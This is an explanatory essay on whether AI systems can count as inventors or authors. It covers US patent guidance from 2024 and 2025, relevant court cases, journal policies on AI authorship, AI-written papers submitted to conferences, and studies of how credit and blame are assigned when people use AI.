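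An inventor needs to have the answer but doesn't need to know that it is right. This test is close to asking who had the decisive idea, except that the idea must form in a human mind. If the decisive idea comes from a model, the legal question is whether the person using the model conceived anything.

### From significant contribution to instrument

The US Patent and Trademark Office has answered this question in two ways. Its first answer, *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024), adopted the test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to the conception of the invention, and the contribution must not be minor compared with the whole invention and must go beyond explaining what specialists already know. The guidance applied this test even to one person working with an AI, who had to pass it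 for every claim, meaning every numbered statement of what the patent protects.

The 2024 guidance acknowledged that an AI may do things that would make a human an inventor, and it gave examiners principles for such cases. Presenting a problem to an AI might not be enough to make a person an inventor, but wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. Merely recognizing that the AI's output was useful was not necessarily enough. Training an AI for a specific problem might be, but simply owning or overseeing the AI was not.

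The office withdrew all of this guidance in November 2025. Under USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), AI systems are "instruments used by human inventors", comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. The joint-inventor test now applies only to collaborations between people. A person who works alone with an AI has to meet the ordinary standard of conception, and the AI's share of the work is not part of the analysis. Officials accept that an AI may generate ideas, and they cite an 1853 case about Samuel Morse's telegraph, which established that an inventor may get information from books or from talking with experts.

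In practice the change probably helps applicants, because examiners normally presume that the people named on a form are the true inventors and no longer have to weigh their contribution against the AI's. On paper, though, the standard has risen for someone working alone, who in 2024 needed to have made a significant contribution and now must have conceived the whole claimed invention. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* also criticizes the new approach for ignoring the differences between AI models and the collaborative way people develop drugs.

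### A chemist asks for a compound

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a compound that will treat a liver disease. The model returns five molecular structures that nobody has made. She makes all five, and the third works in cells. Who conceived that compound?

The chemist had only a goal when she typed her request. The model supplied the structure, but US law does not recognize it as having a mind that can conceive an invention. Conception could therefore have occurred when she read the structure on her screen or when her experiment succeeded. Two older cases that Goldstein and Holman describe suggest opposite answers. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, the chemist who first confirmed a compound's activity was not the inventor, because Moffett had already conceived its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, nobody had already conceived the active compound, so the researcher who identified it among several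 candidates was the inventor.

If a model's output cannot count as a conception, the chemist resembles the successful researcher in the second case. If a judge thought she had merely confirmed a structure she received complete, she would be in MacMillan's position, but there would be nobody like Moffett to hold the patent instead.

The comparison with Morse does not help her much. If she had found the structure in a published book, it would not be new, and she could not patent it. If an expert had suggested it in conversation, the expert would have a claim to be the inventor. Only an AI can give her a complete and new answer without anyone else acquiring a right to it.

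A researcher who uses AI has a stronger claim to be an inventor the more she does herself. In *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, an example the USPTO published with its 2024 guidance, a program scores about 20,000 known compounds by how strongly they should bind to a protein involved in prostate cancer, and a professor picks the top six. She and a postdoctoral researcher make them and find that the best one also binds to the healthy form of the protein, which could cause side effects. They alter its structure to fix this, and both are inventors of the new compound. The colleague who ran the program is not an inventor, because he used only ordinary skill, and neither is the data scientist who had trained it for general use.

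In a second version, the professor and the colleague build a new model specifically to solve the problem, and the model produces the final molecule. The office concluded that both were inventors of a molecule neither had designed, because building the model was an essential step towards it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a standard that requires inventors to have had the complete invention in mind.

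| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a disease and tested what the model proposed | Inventor only if her experiment completed the conception | Depends on whether adopting the model's structure counts as conceiving it |
| Gave the model a target, a binding site and design limits | Possibly an inventor, if she aimed the prompt at a particular solution | Depends on the same point |
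| Altered the model's compound after testing it | Inventor | Inventor of the altered compound |
| Built the model for this problem | Possibly an inventor | Depends on the same point |

The last column is an inference, because US courts have not yet ruled on the 2025 approach. Real projects already fall into the second row. In a 2025 study that Goldstein and Holman discuss, a model generated nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics. After filtering, the team selected 22 to make and test. One, DN1, was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers set the problem and the criteria, but they did not know DN1's structure until the model produced it.

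### Patents that a competitor could attack

Patent office guidance does not bind judges, so the chemist's company may not find out who a court thinks conceived the compound until a competitor challenges the patent. Goldstein and Holman think many such patents could fail. They cite *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, in which the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid in 2026 because it omitted an inventor whom nobody could locate. A company can usually correct a patent that omits a person, but it cannot add an AI as an inventor.

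This argument is weaker than it looks if it treats the AI as a missing inventor. Under *Thaler*, an AI cannot be an inventor, so a patent that doesn't name it omits nobody the law requires. The 2024 guidance made the same point. The more serious problem is that a claim may have no human who conceived the whole invention, and correcting the patent cannot supply one.

A single claim without a human inventor might also invalidate the claims in the same patent that people did conceive, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the US law firm Nixon Peabody. The firm therefore advises companies to make sure that every claim has a human inventor and to keep the prompts that prove it. A prompt that gives the AI particular patients' genetic data and asks for genes meeting set conditions is good evidence, but a request to find any possible treatment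 in all available cancer data is not, unless people did creative work on the output afterwards.

Goldstein and Holman propose that Congress replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the patent statute, drop the inventor's oath, and let the owner of an invention apply without naming any inventor. This would protect investment in drugs that a model designed, which is their main concern. It would do little to address Thaler's original complaint, because a patent would not have to state whether a chemist or a model found the compound.

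### Why journals refuse AI authors

In early 2023, after a few papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, journal editors had to decide whether to allow it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, already required an author to contribute substantially to the work, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. In May 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

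The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers on misconduct, had taken the same position that February. It added that an AI cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement because it has no legal standing. *Nature* and *Science* also ruled out AI authors. So did the preprint server arXiv, which told authors that by signing a paper they take full responsibility for its contents, however the contents were produced.

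University leaders defend the rule in similar terms. Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026) argue in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* that authorship cannot be separated from responsibility, so a language model cannot be an author even when it has helped meaningfully.

### Papers that an AI wrote

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built a system called the AI Scientist to produce machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. The system proposes ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It then writes and runs the code for experiments, plots the results, drafts the paper and has another model review it. In 2025, with the organizers' consent, Sakana's staff submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones.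 One of the three, a report of a negative result, received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed to do.

The acceptance shows that an AI could by then write a paper that passed as ordinary work at a workshop. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences do, and Sakana's staff judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the three from a larger batch. Jedlička cites evaluations which found that the AI Scientist cited the literature inaccurately, often mistook known ideas for new ones, and ruined many of its experiments with coding errors. The systems tested are now old, and current agents would probably do much better.

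Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI as the first author of every paper, with people as supporting authors. AI reviewers assessed the submissions first, and human experts then evaluated the strongest. The conference accepted 48 of roughly 300 papers. Authors also had to fill in a checklist stating how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from people and how much from AI. The checklist was arguably more informative than the byline, because every paper had an AI as first author but the AI's share of the work varied.

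### Responsibility or contribution

Editors who refuse AI authors say that authorship requires both contribution and responsibility. Responsibility matters in practice because somebody must correct mistakes, answer questions and face the consequences of misconduct. Lotz and Wenzel cite the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who argue that being responsible gives people a reason to make sure their work is correct. Unlike a researcher, a language model has no reputation or job to lose if its paper turns out to be wrong.

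The rule has exceptions for people. Journals publish papers by researchers who died before publication and can no longer answer for the work. Editors accept this because the living authors can answer for it and the dead researcher committed to it while alive. An AI that wrote most of a paper with human co-authors would meet the first condition but not the second, unless an instruction to follow a person's goals counts as a commitment.

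The responsibility condition also creates a problem for human authors. Lotz and Wenzel hold that only those who can check a result can bear responsibility for it. They report that even when models search the web, between a quarter and a half of their citations point to a real source that does not support the claim, so a lot of checking is needed. By their standard, a person who signs a paper she cannot check is not a responsible author either. Levent Alpöge, for example, had to rely on Lean for the parts of the Riemann proof that were beyond him.

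If contribution were enough for authorship, bylines would be more accurate, and the agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof would have a good claim to be listed. But readers could no longer expect to be able to ask an author about the work, and most of the scientific record depends on that.

Editors could list the people who contributed to a paper separately from those who vouch for it. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, then a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, and two colleagues proposed in *When Authorship Fails* that papers should list what each contributor had done and name guarantors who vouch for the whole. They had in mind large medical teams in which nobody had done everything, but their scheme also suits AI well, since a model could be a contributor without being a guarantor. It would also expose papers that nobody is able to vouch for.

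### Less credit, the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use a language model deserve less credit for good work, because it took less skill and effort, but full blame for harmful work. Blame requires only carelessness, which is just as possible with an AI as without one.

In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Earp and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge somebody who had produced a beneficial or harmful text without AI, with an ordinary language model, or with one trained on that person's own earlier writing. Participants generally gave more credit for a beneficial text when the model had been trained on the user's own writing. Using AI did not reduce blame for a harmful text, and British participants blamed users of either model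 more than people who had used none. The kind of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, and scientists may judge one another differently.

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Participants rated employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got other kinds of help. Participants also expected others to judge them this way for using AI, and were less willing to tell managers and colleagues that they used it.

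Such penalties give researchers a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose a researcher working alone publishes one paper a year and is right 90% of the time. A correct paper earns her 10 points of reputation and a wrong one loses her 30, so she can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points a year. With AI she writes two papers a year, equally reliable. If she discloses this and colleagues halve the credit but not the blame, she can expect 2 × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30) = 3 points, half of what she got from one paper without AI. If she says nothing, she can expect 12. Complying with a journal's disclosure rule would therefore lose her nine points, which is one reason not to assume that the 56% of papers in De Bie's count with no statement about AI were produced without it.

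### What a missing name hides and a present one excuses

If a byline omits the AI, readers may not be able to tell which parts of a paper a model produced, or which model it was. This matters when people later discover that a particular system tends to make a particular mistake. Jedlička describes an invented disease, "Bixonimania", that appeared in preprints under the name of a researcher who did not exist. Several chatbots repeated it as fact, and so did human researchers who relied on them. An editor trying to find every paper affected by such an error needs to know which papers used AI output.

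Patents show even less of an AI's role. Companies have much more reason to keep careful records of what their employees told the AI than of what it contributed. If a foreign application names a person and an AI as joint inventors, the applicant has to leave the AI off the American form. Germany's wording for Thaler is unusual because it names a person as the inventor and also describes what the machine did.

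If an AI is named as an author, its human co-authors could blame it for an invented reference or a faulty analysis that they should have caught. Nobody could discipline the AI, and its maker may have withdrawn it by the time a reader finds the mistake. The maker would also get free advertising from every paper that named its model, without taking responsibility for the results.

Some researchers now credit an AI without making it an author. Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026), in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, survey 61 AI agent systems for computational chemistry. The paper's contribution statement credits the "AI Dral Group", a collective of research agents, alongside the three human authors, who take full responsibility. It says the agents "assisted with" the survey database, intermediate drafts, figures and final polishing. The methods section describes a larger role, in which the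 agents assembled the survey, built the database, and wrote the intermediate versions of the article and the code behind every count and table.

One of the three human authors, Hassan Nawaz, extended and revised the first draft and prepared the initial survey. A person who had done the agents' work would have had at least as good a claim to be listed as an author as he did. The contributions statement alone gives the right names but understates what the agents did.

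The disclosure also reveals a conflict of interest that the agents could not have declared for themselves. They ran partly on Protomia, one of the 61 systems in the survey, and Pavlo Dral, who directed the work, co-founded the company that develops it. He and his colleagues say they scored it by the same rules as every other system.
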